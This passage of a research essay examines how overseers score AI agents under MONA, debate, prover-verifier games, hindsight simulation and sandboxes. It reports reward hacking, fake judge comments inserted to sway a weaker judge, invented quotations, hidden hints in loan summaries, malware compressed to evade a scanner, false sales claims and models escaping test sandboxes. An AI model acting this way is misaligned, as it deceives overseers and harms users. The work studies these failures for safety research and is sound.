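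The difference is probably because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the explanation. A table of facts about a student doesn't show whether that student passed, so the reader can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. An overseer reading a rationale for an untried configuration has much the same problem.

People can learn which adviser to trust, but they seem to need feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. In earlier conversations, the assistant had argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without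 this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. An overseer setting a foresight-based reward for an unfamiliar action has no such feedback, even from similar cases.

The closest evidence on unforeseeable consequences comes from forecasting tournaments, because people judge the rationales before anyone knows the outcomes. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Other forecasters had rated the usefulness of 5,190 rationales without seeing the accompanying probabilities. A rationale's average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast, but 0.62 with the rationale's length, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

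An AI model did better on the same rationales. It checked each one for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as considering how often similar events had happened. The combined score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy. No method could get close to 1, because a sensible forecast of a single event can still turn out wrong. In a separate dataset, human ratings did about as well as the AI on individual forecasts.

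Karvetski and colleagues found that the AI's scores were better at identifying poor forecasts than the best ones. This suggests that an overseer should use rationales mainly to lower an action's score. In the database example, it could keep the −3.3 for an unconvincing rationale but cap the score for a convincing one at 6, to avoid over-rewarding good writing. The agent would still gain about 9 points by making a bad rationale convincing, though, and the tournament doesn't show how accurate any rating would be when the agent has that incentive.

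In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it although the cart contained only two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people using this display missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of the paper's three studies had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But the participants could see what the agent had done, which should be easier to judge than a forecast. *Gaming the Judge* (2026)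 found that AI judges are easily misled too, approving many more failed web tasks when the agent misdescribes its progress.

### Adding a critic

An agent has no reason to point out the flaws in its own proposal, but a second agent does if the overseer rewards it for finding them. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in 2018 and called the method debate. In one version, a proposer defends an action, a critic argues against it, and a judge decides. If the proposer's reward is *r*, a number between 0 and 1, the critic's is 1 − *r*, so one reward rises only when the other falls. The judge's verdict could serve as the foresight-based reward in MONA.

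Suppose bad rationales have become as convincing as good ones, so the configuration is worth 6 again. Suppose also that a critic finds a convincing objection to 70% of the configurations that silence the dashboard and to 10% of those that work. The configuration's average value is then about 8.5 without a convincing objection and about −2.7 with one. An overseer that re-indexes whenever there is a convincing objection averages 7.7 points. But the critic also gains from making false objections convincing. If it learns to object convincingly to 70% of the working configurations too, its objections no longer help tell the two kinds apart, and the correct score is 6 whether it objects or not.

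Debate relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, and on the critic knowing about the harm. A critic that is a copy of the agent could reveal a timing leak only if the agent had noticed the leak and left it out of its rationale.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge recognize wrong answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, so it never had to argue for something it believed was false. In the comparison condition, the judge read only the solution and the proposer's defense of it. This defense made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the solution was right.

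The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
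|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could measure whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does and whether the judge tests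 its claims.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the agent to repeat it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique hardly ever changed the verdict. All the tasks had answers that a program could check, and Elasky and colleagues say they have not shown that the benefit extends to work such as designing experiments. An untried database configuration falls between these two kinds of task, because the judge could check a critic's claim that a setting turns off the slow-query counter but might have no way to check a claim about how customers' queries will change next month.

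People also did better with a critic in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, though the claims had known answers. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy stayed about the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, when participants questioned a single AI that argued for one answer.

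The debate group started below 50%, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above guessing. Pooling several people's verdicts and weighting them by confidence brought accuracy to 65.3%. Individuals who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of cases met that threshold. An overseer could use these high-confidence verdicts and abstain on the rest.

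For AI judges, the results varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts in small panels. Copies in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, which is a reason to use varied judges.

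A debater can also win votes through presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, while relying on the same evidence from the story. The tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater would probably gain less, though one trained to win might gain more.

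### When the agent trains against the judge

The agents in those experiments didn't learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that did. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge read the agent's written solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The agent's reward was the share of votes in its favor.

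Without a critic, the judge had only the agent's account to judge from, much like an overseer who reads a rationale. The agent's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. It learned to write authoritatively and to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

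The team then trained the same model to play the critic as well. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the agent's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for an agent trained on the true answers. Staying near the peak matters more, because an overseer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

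The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded that one was correct. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to short answers, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the agent reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness. So a reply can help during training, even though Elasky and colleagues found that it added nothing with fixed models.

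Kenton and colleagues also tested something close to Christiano's worry about knowledge that hints can't convey. They used the true answers to train a critic, which learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge was hard to sway or that its feedback was too noisy. The critic learned to recognize whether a solution was right much more easily than it learned to convince a weaker judge, even in mathematics, where an argument can be checked line by line.

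Another recent experiment came close to the worked example's case in which bad rationales are as convincing as good ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small judge accepted at least 99.9% of the agent's finished but wrong answers between training steps 101 and 150. It also accepted most wrong answers that broke off before the end. Many of the errors were ordinary, such as an arithmetic slip or a wrong setup, and the researchers saw no strange strings of text designed to confuse the judge. A high score from such a judge carries almost no information about whether the answer is right.

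### Training for explanations that can be checked

Developers can also train the agent to write explanations that a weaker judge can verify. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. A good proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of true claims, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false claim except with a small probability. The overseer in the database example loses soundness when bad rationales become as convincing as good ones.

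In a prover–verifier game, developers train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Typically, they also train a dishonest prover to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the verifier learns to catch them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which such training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. But the paper points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check perfectly. A person may make a mistake even on a prescribed check, and an honest model may give a poor answer to a fair question.

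Requiring the agent to use a tidy format is not enough. When Kenton and colleagues told their agent to write its solutions in short numbered steps, its accuracy reached a lower peak than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly.

Training a model to produce checkable solutions also makes it less accurate than training it only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes dividing the work between two models. The first, a solver, learns only to find correct answers. Developers then freeze the solver and train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answers. In the database example, the model that chooses the settings would not be rewarded for writing convincingly, but the translator would, so the verifier would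 have to be good enough to catch a false explanation.

Developers can train a solver to be correct only on tasks where they can recognize a correct answer. An overseer would have to hope that a solver that learns to write checkable explanations on those tasks will also write them for actions whose results nobody knows yet. The odd-looking memory limit may not have a checkable explanation.

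## Can the score wait until the outcome is known?

Outcome-based scoring seems to remove the need for a forecast. The overseer lets the action run, measures what happens and uses the result as the score. It doesn't need to understand why an odd-looking memory limit should work, because it can measure whether queries get faster. The agent also gains nothing by writing a persuasive rationale.

If the company has 1,000 similar databases, trying the new configuration on one of them is as informative as an adviser who is always right, and that information would be worth about 3,000 points. If the configuration fails, the company loses 10 points on that database instead of gaining 5, so it is only 15 points worse off.

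But the company judges its databases by the dashboard, which reads +10 whether the settings speed up the queries or only stop the count. Because that reading is equally likely in both cases, the chance of success stays at 80% and the correct score is still 6. An overseer that records what it observes gives 10, so the configuration's lead over re-indexing grows from 1 point to 5, and training pushes the agent toward it five times as hard. Waiting makes the score worse here because the forecast allowed for a possible hack.

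Trying to fix this by adding another measurement, such as a monitor that penalizes suspicious behavior, can backfire. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to earn a profit. The agent discovers a criminal scheme that involves sending out malicious code, and a scanner catches it. If training rewards the profit and penalizes only what the scanner detects, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no reward unless the overseer sees some reason to approve of it, even if the overseer has never thought about scanners.

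A single outcome can mislead even when it is measured accurately. The maintenance job that fails on random nights scores 10 or −10, and only the average over many nights shows that it is worth 6. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out a related problem with training on outcomes alone. Such training reinforces a lucky success as much as a confident one, and it penalizes an expected failure as much as an overconfident one, although the overconfident one is more likely to recur. The paper proposes basing the training signal on the gap between what the agent expected and what happened. That could help with luck, but it wouldn't catch the silenced dashboard, where there is no gap because the agent expects a good reading and gets one.

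### From pure forecasts to ordinary training

Many options lie between a pure forecast and a measured outcome. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to build the foresight-based reward, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table shows how each applies to the database.

| How the overseer gets the score | In the database example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the job | Engineers ask whether the settings would help them fix the database themselves | Good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out get no credit |
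| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The overseer estimates the value of the settings | The agent can make a bad action look good |
| Asks a stronger predictor | Traders bet on next month's dashboard | The predictor may foresee a high reading without mentioning the hack |
| Finishes the job itself, in a simulator or for real | Engineers complete the repair and score the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
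| Has the agent finish the job in a simulator | The agent completes the repair on a copy | The agent can exploit anything the simulator includes |
| Has the agent finish for real and credits earlier steps with the result | The real dashboard sets the score | This is ordinary training |

Prediction markets have the weakness that Lindner conceded to Filan. In the loan setting, traders who noticed that a summary hinted at the applicant's nationality would bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why they had bet that way.

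Using an imperfect simulator instead of the real world rules out some hacks, because the agent has no incentive to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues still think that letting the agent finish in a simulator gives up most of MONA's benefits. Their ranking rests mainly on argument. They left testing it in realistic settings to others, and Heath's training runs with learned overseers were too short to settle the question.

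They did test one case, in the loan setting, where a fixed model took the overseer's place. The agent wrote a summary, the fixed model used it to accept or reject the applicant, and the result became the foresight-based reward for the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A decision maker that doesn't know the applicant's nationality can be right 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that can infer it can average 1. A summary that reveals the nationality could therefore raise the average reward by up to 0.6.

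The short-sighted agent still got no credit for anything it did later, but it soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed model's decisions followed the tone. When the team swapped the nationality label, the decisions changed. The agent normally needs two steps for this hack, hinting at the nationality and then acting on the hint. Here the fixed model acted on the hint, so the agent could earn the whole reward just by hinting.

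Another test showed that the hack needs little cooperation from the model reading the summaries. The team gave summaries from an agent in ordinary training to a fixed model and compared the model's decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the agent had only a small advantage, because it was exploiting the way any such model reacts to a negative summary. It learned only later to read its own hints better than the fixed model could. A human overseer who finishes a job for the agent also has predictable habits, so replacing the fixed model with a person wouldn't necessarily prevent the hack.

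### Counting a few real rewards

The overseer can also count the real rewards for a limited number of steps and forecast only what comes after them. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia, where M is the optimization horizon. If M = 1 stands for MONA, the agent maximizes the expected value of

r^I(i) + γ·r^I(i+1) + … + γ^(M−1)·r^I(i+M−1) + r^A(i+M−1).

The foresight-based reward r^A now covers only what happens after the last of the M steps. When the M steps cover the whole task, there is nothing left to forecast, and the method becomes ordinary training.

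The team tried different horizons in the camera game. They made the forecasts by calculating how well a player who always behaved as intended would do from each position, then adding random errors. With perfect forecasts, MONA produced the intended behavior, while long horizons produced hacking. With noisier forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even when the errors were large, some horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

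Suppose again that the intended route takes ten moves and the camera-blocking route takes twenty. Without a forecast, an agent that looks fewer than ten moves ahead finds only the penalty for moving, while one that looks twenty moves ahead finds that blocking the camera earns the reward twice. From this starting position, any horizon from 10 to 19 moves lets the agent find the intended route but not the hack. If the overseer can forecast well, the designer can use a shorter horizon, because the overseer can reward progress toward the hole before the box drops in.

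A bad forecast can be worse than none. Without a forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy forecasts. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box.

The team also changed the setup so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. The longer the hack took, the longer the horizon could safely be. But designers usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to guess low.

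A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better after two steps turns out badly later. An agent can also carry out a hack that takes longer than its horizon if the preparatory steps happen to be rewarded on their own.

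Real rewards can make up for a poor forecast only if they are accurate. In the camera game, the first box really is worth 1, and the reward becomes misleading only when a second box goes in. In the database example, the misleading reading comes right after the change, so any horizon that includes that reading rewards the hack.

### Forecasts that learn from results

Christiano objects that an overseer who accepts "it worked" as a reason for a high score faces the original problem again, because the agent may know why the action only looked good. For example, an agent rewarded when its owner seems to have gained resources could convince the owner of a gain that never happened. He adds that the same problem can arise even if the overseer never looks at the outcome of the action being scored, because the overseer may still trust earlier successes that were false, as with the disabled attack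 detector.

Suppose the overseer scores each new configuration by forecast alone but remembers how earlier ones turned out. It believes that a quiet dashboard is twice as likely when the settings work as when they don't, but it is equally likely either way. The overseer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a configuration works. After five quiet dashboards, the odds have doubled five times to 128 to 1, and the forecast has risen from 6 to about 9.8, even though the five readings contained no information. The overseer has still followed MONA's rule, which forbids using an action's own outcome to score that action.

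Some training methods deliberately use results to shape forecasts. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a model predicts how a task will unfold before it starts. After the task ends, a copy of the model that can also see what happened makes a better-informed prediction, and training moves the original prediction toward it. The method is meant to improve an agent's foresight, but a developer could train an overseer the same way. If the records of what happened contained only dashboard readings, this training could move the overseer into Filan's middle zone of knowledge.

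The records are more trustworthy when the forecaster can't influence them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains forecasters on real events whose outcomes are already known, and hides all information dated after the forecast. Whoever settles the outcome can use later evidence, while an AI judge scoring a forecast in advance has only the forecaster's information. An overseer could learn about databases from other companies' records in much the same way, preferably from changes that no agent had optimized to look good on a dashboard. Those records still wouldn't cover a configuration that nobody had tried.

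### The case for hindsight

Another weakness of forecasts is that the agent's own words can change them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *RLHS* that overseers should see an outcome before they give a score. In their main experiments, they trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the chatbot could see the product details.

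In standard training, the customer rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation. In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer rated it after making a decision and learning whether the product met the requirement. A larger language model played the customer and simulated the outcome. The researchers measured the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

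A small chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its average rating was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. The team then tested two versions of another chatbot on 200 people.

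| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so their immediate ratings gave almost no warning.

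The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, customers' utility was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes and has no incentive to try. An overseer that reads the agent's rationales could likewise have a separate model forecast the consequences without seeing the rationales.

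They also calculate how much an overseer can miss by watching for only N steps after the conversation. If the reward at each step varies by at most R, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The limit covers only what happens after the overseer stops watching, and assumes that everything the overseer saw before then was accurate.

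Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight addresses flattery and other single-step hacks but can encourage the multi-step hacks they are concerned with. They cite their loan experiment as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it will be safer to keep foresight-based rewards and deal with single-step hacks in other ways.

The two results are compatible. In the shop, the product details came from a table that the chatbot couldn't change, and a product either had 8K resolution or didn't, so hindsight corrected the customer's false belief. In the loan setting, the decisions were correct according to the data, but the agent had reached them in a way its designers had forbidden, which the outcome couldn't reveal. Hindsight would help the database overseer if it showed how long customers waited, but not if it showed only the dashboard.

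Simulated hindsight is less useful when nobody knows what an action will do. If the simulator's model has no data on the new settings and starts with an estimated 80% chance of success, running it 1,000 times might produce about 800 successes, which only repeats the estimate. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes.

### Next states, reversible trials and sandboxes

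An overseer might look at only a small part of the outcome. In a discussion of MONA, one of its developers recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action a computer-using agent takes. An overseer who isn't paying attention might approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table. Seeing the page that opens would prevent many such mistakes. Showing this page should also be fairly safe, because a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the immediate situation, and the overseer still doesn't see what happens later.

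This would help with re-indexing on a nearly full disk, since the overseer would see the disk fill up, but not with the silenced dashboard, which looks good immediately. The protection also depends on the size of a step. The same developer suggested that one step might contain about 100 small actions such as clicks, and the state after 100 clicks can already include the result of a short hack.

The company can learn more from a trial it can undo. Engineers could apply the new configuration to one database, measure how long customers wait, and restore the old settings if the waits don't improve. The trial has to last long enough for any harm to appear. If a problem is equally likely to appear on any day and takes 30 days to appear on average, a three-day trial has only about a 10% chance of catching it, while a 90-day trial has about a 95% chance.

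Some effects can't be undone. If an outsider has learned customers' identities through a timing leak, restoring the settings won't make them forget. Restoring the settings also won't reverse what the agent learned, so if the training program has already rewarded it for a dashboard that showed no alerts, the developers have to discard that update as well.

To limit the incentive to fake a good result, the overseer could let a trial lower a forecast but never raise it. The new configuration would then score at most 6, however good the dashboard looked. But if the measurement is accurate, the configuration would score 6 when it worked and −10 when it didn't, for an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2.8. Training would then favor re-indexing, which scores 5, even though the configuration is worth 6 on average. The fallback system that Overman and Bayati tested instead uses observed harm to adjust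 its general level of caution, but it also needs an accurate measurement.

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the real environment. As long as the isolation holds, the agent can make mistakes there without harming customers or anything else outside. But the sandbox has no real customers, so the overseer can't use it to learn how their queries will change next month.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which that assumption failed. The company was testing Claude models on security exercises and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. One of these incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Careful configuration doesn't guarantee isolation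 either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed a case in which several models broke out of an isolated test environment.

These were tests, not training runs, but an overseer who scores actions in a sandbox relies on the same isolation. An overseer who believes that nothing in the sandbox can do real harm has no reason to give harmful-looking actions a low score. An automated monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the monitors missed the incident Anthropic found most concerning because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

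Behavior in a sandbox may also be a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. In a simulated replication of that incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world, since the models were right that they were in a simulation.

### Outcomes a program can check

Some outcomes are reliable enough to replace the forecast completely. Farquhar and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's Move 37 turned out to be very good because the rules of Go specify the reward perfectly. When a reward may be wrong, a strategy that no human understands could be a discovery or could exploit an error in the reward, and people can't always tell which.

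Computer-checked proofs offer similar reliability outside games. The agent writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by the permitted rules. The overseer doesn't have to predict whether a strange intermediate result will be useful. If it isn't, the proof fails and only computing time is lost. An agent that can't add axioms or tamper with the checker can't get a false statement past a sound kernel, however many steps it plans ahead. Ordinary training, which passes credit back over hundreds of steps, is therefore much less risky here than in the database example.

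Unit tests are also mechanical, but they check only the inputs somebody chose. In MONA's coding experiment, an agent could pass them by listing the expected inputs and returning the right answer for each. MONA doesn't prevent this because it takes only a single action. The team discouraged it with a penalty of 0.002 per character of code. A formal proof can cover every possible input, so a list of memorized answers wouldn't be enough.

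The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the overseer wanted. If the agent writes the statement too, it can choose one that is easy to prove, just as the coding agent chose tests that were easy to pass. So a person has to write the statement or check it carefully, which is usually much easier than following the proof.

Most useful work can't be stated so precisely. The company could ask for a proof that a rewritten query always returns the same records as the original, and reward the agent only if the proof passes. But no proof could show that customers will wait less next month, because that depends on what the customers do.

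## Does an overseer that allows for its own uncertainty turn the agent into an imitator?

For most useful work, then, the overseer still has to forecast. If it gives low scores to actions whose consequences it can't forecast well, the agent may score highest by doing what the overseer would have done. Developers can get that behavior more easily through imitation learning, which trains a model to copy records of an expert's behavior. A pessimistic overseer is worth having only if the agent can still learn to do better than the overseer. It can if some improvements raise the score by more than the overseer lowers it for uncertainty.

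### One step better than the expert

Without any discount, MONA does at least as well as imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an overseer who scores each action by what an expert would achieve if the expert took over right afterward. Let V(s) be the total reward the expert earns on average from situation *s*, and let

Q(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + average of V(s′),

where s′ is the situation that action *a* leads to. The MONA agent takes the action with the highest Q. The expert's own action has a Q of exactly V(s), so the agent's action has a Q of at least V(s). Taking one step the agent's way and leaving the rest to the expert is therefore never worse than leaving everything to the expert. The same argument applies to the next step and to every step after it.

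The gain also adds up over a task. Call Q(s, a) − V(s) the action's advantage over the expert. If we add up the advantages along the agent's path, the V terms cancel from one step to the next, which leaves

agent's average total − expert's average total = average sum of the advantages.

If a repair takes ten steps and at each step the overseer recognizes an option 0.5 points better than the expert's choice, the agent ends up 5 points ahead. Farquhar and colleagues call this a one-step improvement over the expert, and imitation a zero-step improvement. Ordinary training will typically earn more reward than either, but it also leads to multi-step hacking.

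The forecast in this theorem assumes that the expert finishes the job, so plans that only the agent could complete get no credit. The theorem also uses reward as measured. If the expert's value is a dashboard reading, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's reading will be at least as good as the expert's.

### What a discount changes

A pessimistic overseer replaces Q(s, a) with a lower score, L(s, a). Two assumptions are enough to keep the guarantee. Each score must be a valid lower bound, so that L is never above Q, and the score for the overseer's own choice must be exact. (The overseer now plays the part of the expert.) The agent picks the action with the highest L, so

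Q(agent's action) ≥ L(agent's action) ≥ L(overseer's action) = V(s).

The agent's advantage is therefore never negative at any step, and it never does worse on average than the overseer would have done.

To see when the agent merely copies, write each score as the overseer's best estimate minus a discount for uncertainty. The agent copies the overseer exactly when, for every other action,

discount > estimated advantage.

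If any action has an advantage larger than its discount, the agent acts differently from the overseer in that situation. The discount affects which action the agent chooses, not what the action is worth. In the ten-step repair, a discount of 0.3 per step would preserve the whole 5-point gain, while 0.6 would remove all of it.

In the database example, the overseer would re-index, which is worth 5. Besides the new configuration, the table lists the odd-looking memory limit, with an assumed spread of 4, and re-indexing at night, when few customers are connected. The overseer subtracts *k* standard deviations from each average. An action beats re-indexing if *k* is smaller than its average advantage over re-indexing divided by its standard deviation.

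| Action | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage | Beats re-indexing if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New configuration | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Odd memory limit | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Re-indexing at night | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With *k* = 1, the agent re-indexes at night. It isn't an imitator, but its one improvement is a small variation on what the overseer already does. This kind of discount favors improvements that are large compared with the overseer's uncertainty about them, and small changes to familiar actions often meet that condition more easily than new ideas do.

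The guarantee is hard to satisfy because the configuration is really worth either 10 or −10, so only a score of −10 is certain to be a valid lower bound, and that requires *k* = 2. A smaller discount gives a bound that holds on average, if the overseer's 80% estimate is right. The agent then does no worse than the overseer on average over many different configurations, but it can still do much worse with this one.

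If a bound is wrong, the agent can lose up to the amount by which the score exceeds the action's real value. The five reward models that scored a quiet dashboard as if it meant a fast database gave the configuration 7.6, even after a discount of two standard deviations. The agent would choose it and get −10 instead of 5, a loss of 15 points on every database. A wide search makes such errors more likely, as it does with averages. If each bound has a 95% chance of holding, about five in 100 will be wrong.

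The assumption about the overseer's own choice can also be wrong. If the overseer is also unsure about re-indexing and lowers its score by 2 points, the agent may pick something up to 2 points worse than re-indexing. If the overseer is confident but hasn't noticed that the disk is full, the agent will copy the overseer's mistake.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

Researchers have studied the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from existing records and can't try anything new. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that pessimism connects the two methods.

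Rashidinejad and colleagues begin with a case where a learner goes wrong by picking the action with the highest average payoff in its records. One action always pays ½. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth only ¼. If the records include ten of these worse actions, each tried once, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them paid 1. Its average is then 1, so the learner picks it. They prove that, for any number of records from 500 up, there are problems where this learner loses almost 0.3 per choice on average, even though more than 90% of the records are of the best action.

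Their remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as an action appears more often:

penalty = √(log(2 × number of actions/δ) / (2n)),

where *n* is how often the action appears in the records and δ is the acceptable chance that some bound is wrong. Because the number of actions is in the formula, the penalty grows with the number of candidates, which protects against the search problem above. With 11 actions, 1,000 records and δ = 0.001, the penalty is about 2.24 for an action tried once and 0.07 for one tried 990 times. The lucky action now scores −1.24 and the reliable one 0.43. An unusual action with an average of 0.75 would have to appear about 49 times before the learner preferred it.

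If the penalty is very large, the averages stop mattering and the learner picks whichever action appears most often, which is imitation. With no penalty, it picks the action with the best average. Penalties in between produce a mixture of the two.

How much the agent should imitate depends on who produced the records. If the best action makes up 80% of 100 records, copying the most common action has an expected loss of less than one in a billion. The pessimistic rule's guaranteed bound on expected loss is only about 0.11, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the best action makes up a sixth of the records, copying the most common one can fail completely, while the pessimistic bound rises only to about 0.24. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty strength is optimal in both kinds of case.

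That result is for a single repeated decision. When there are *S* different situations and *N* records, the pessimistic learner's expected loss is of the order of

√(S × (C − 1)/N) + S/N,

again ignoring logarithms. C measures how far the records depart from those of an ideal expert, and equals 1 if they come from one. The first term then disappears, and the learner does as well as an imitator. With 10 situations and 10,000 records, the loss is of the order of 0.001 for expert records and 0.03 if C is 2. No method can do better than this formula by more than constants and logarithms, and the learner doesn't need to know which kind of records it has. So a well-chosen penalty makes the agent behave like an imitator when imitation is the right thing to do, and still lets it learn from mixed records.

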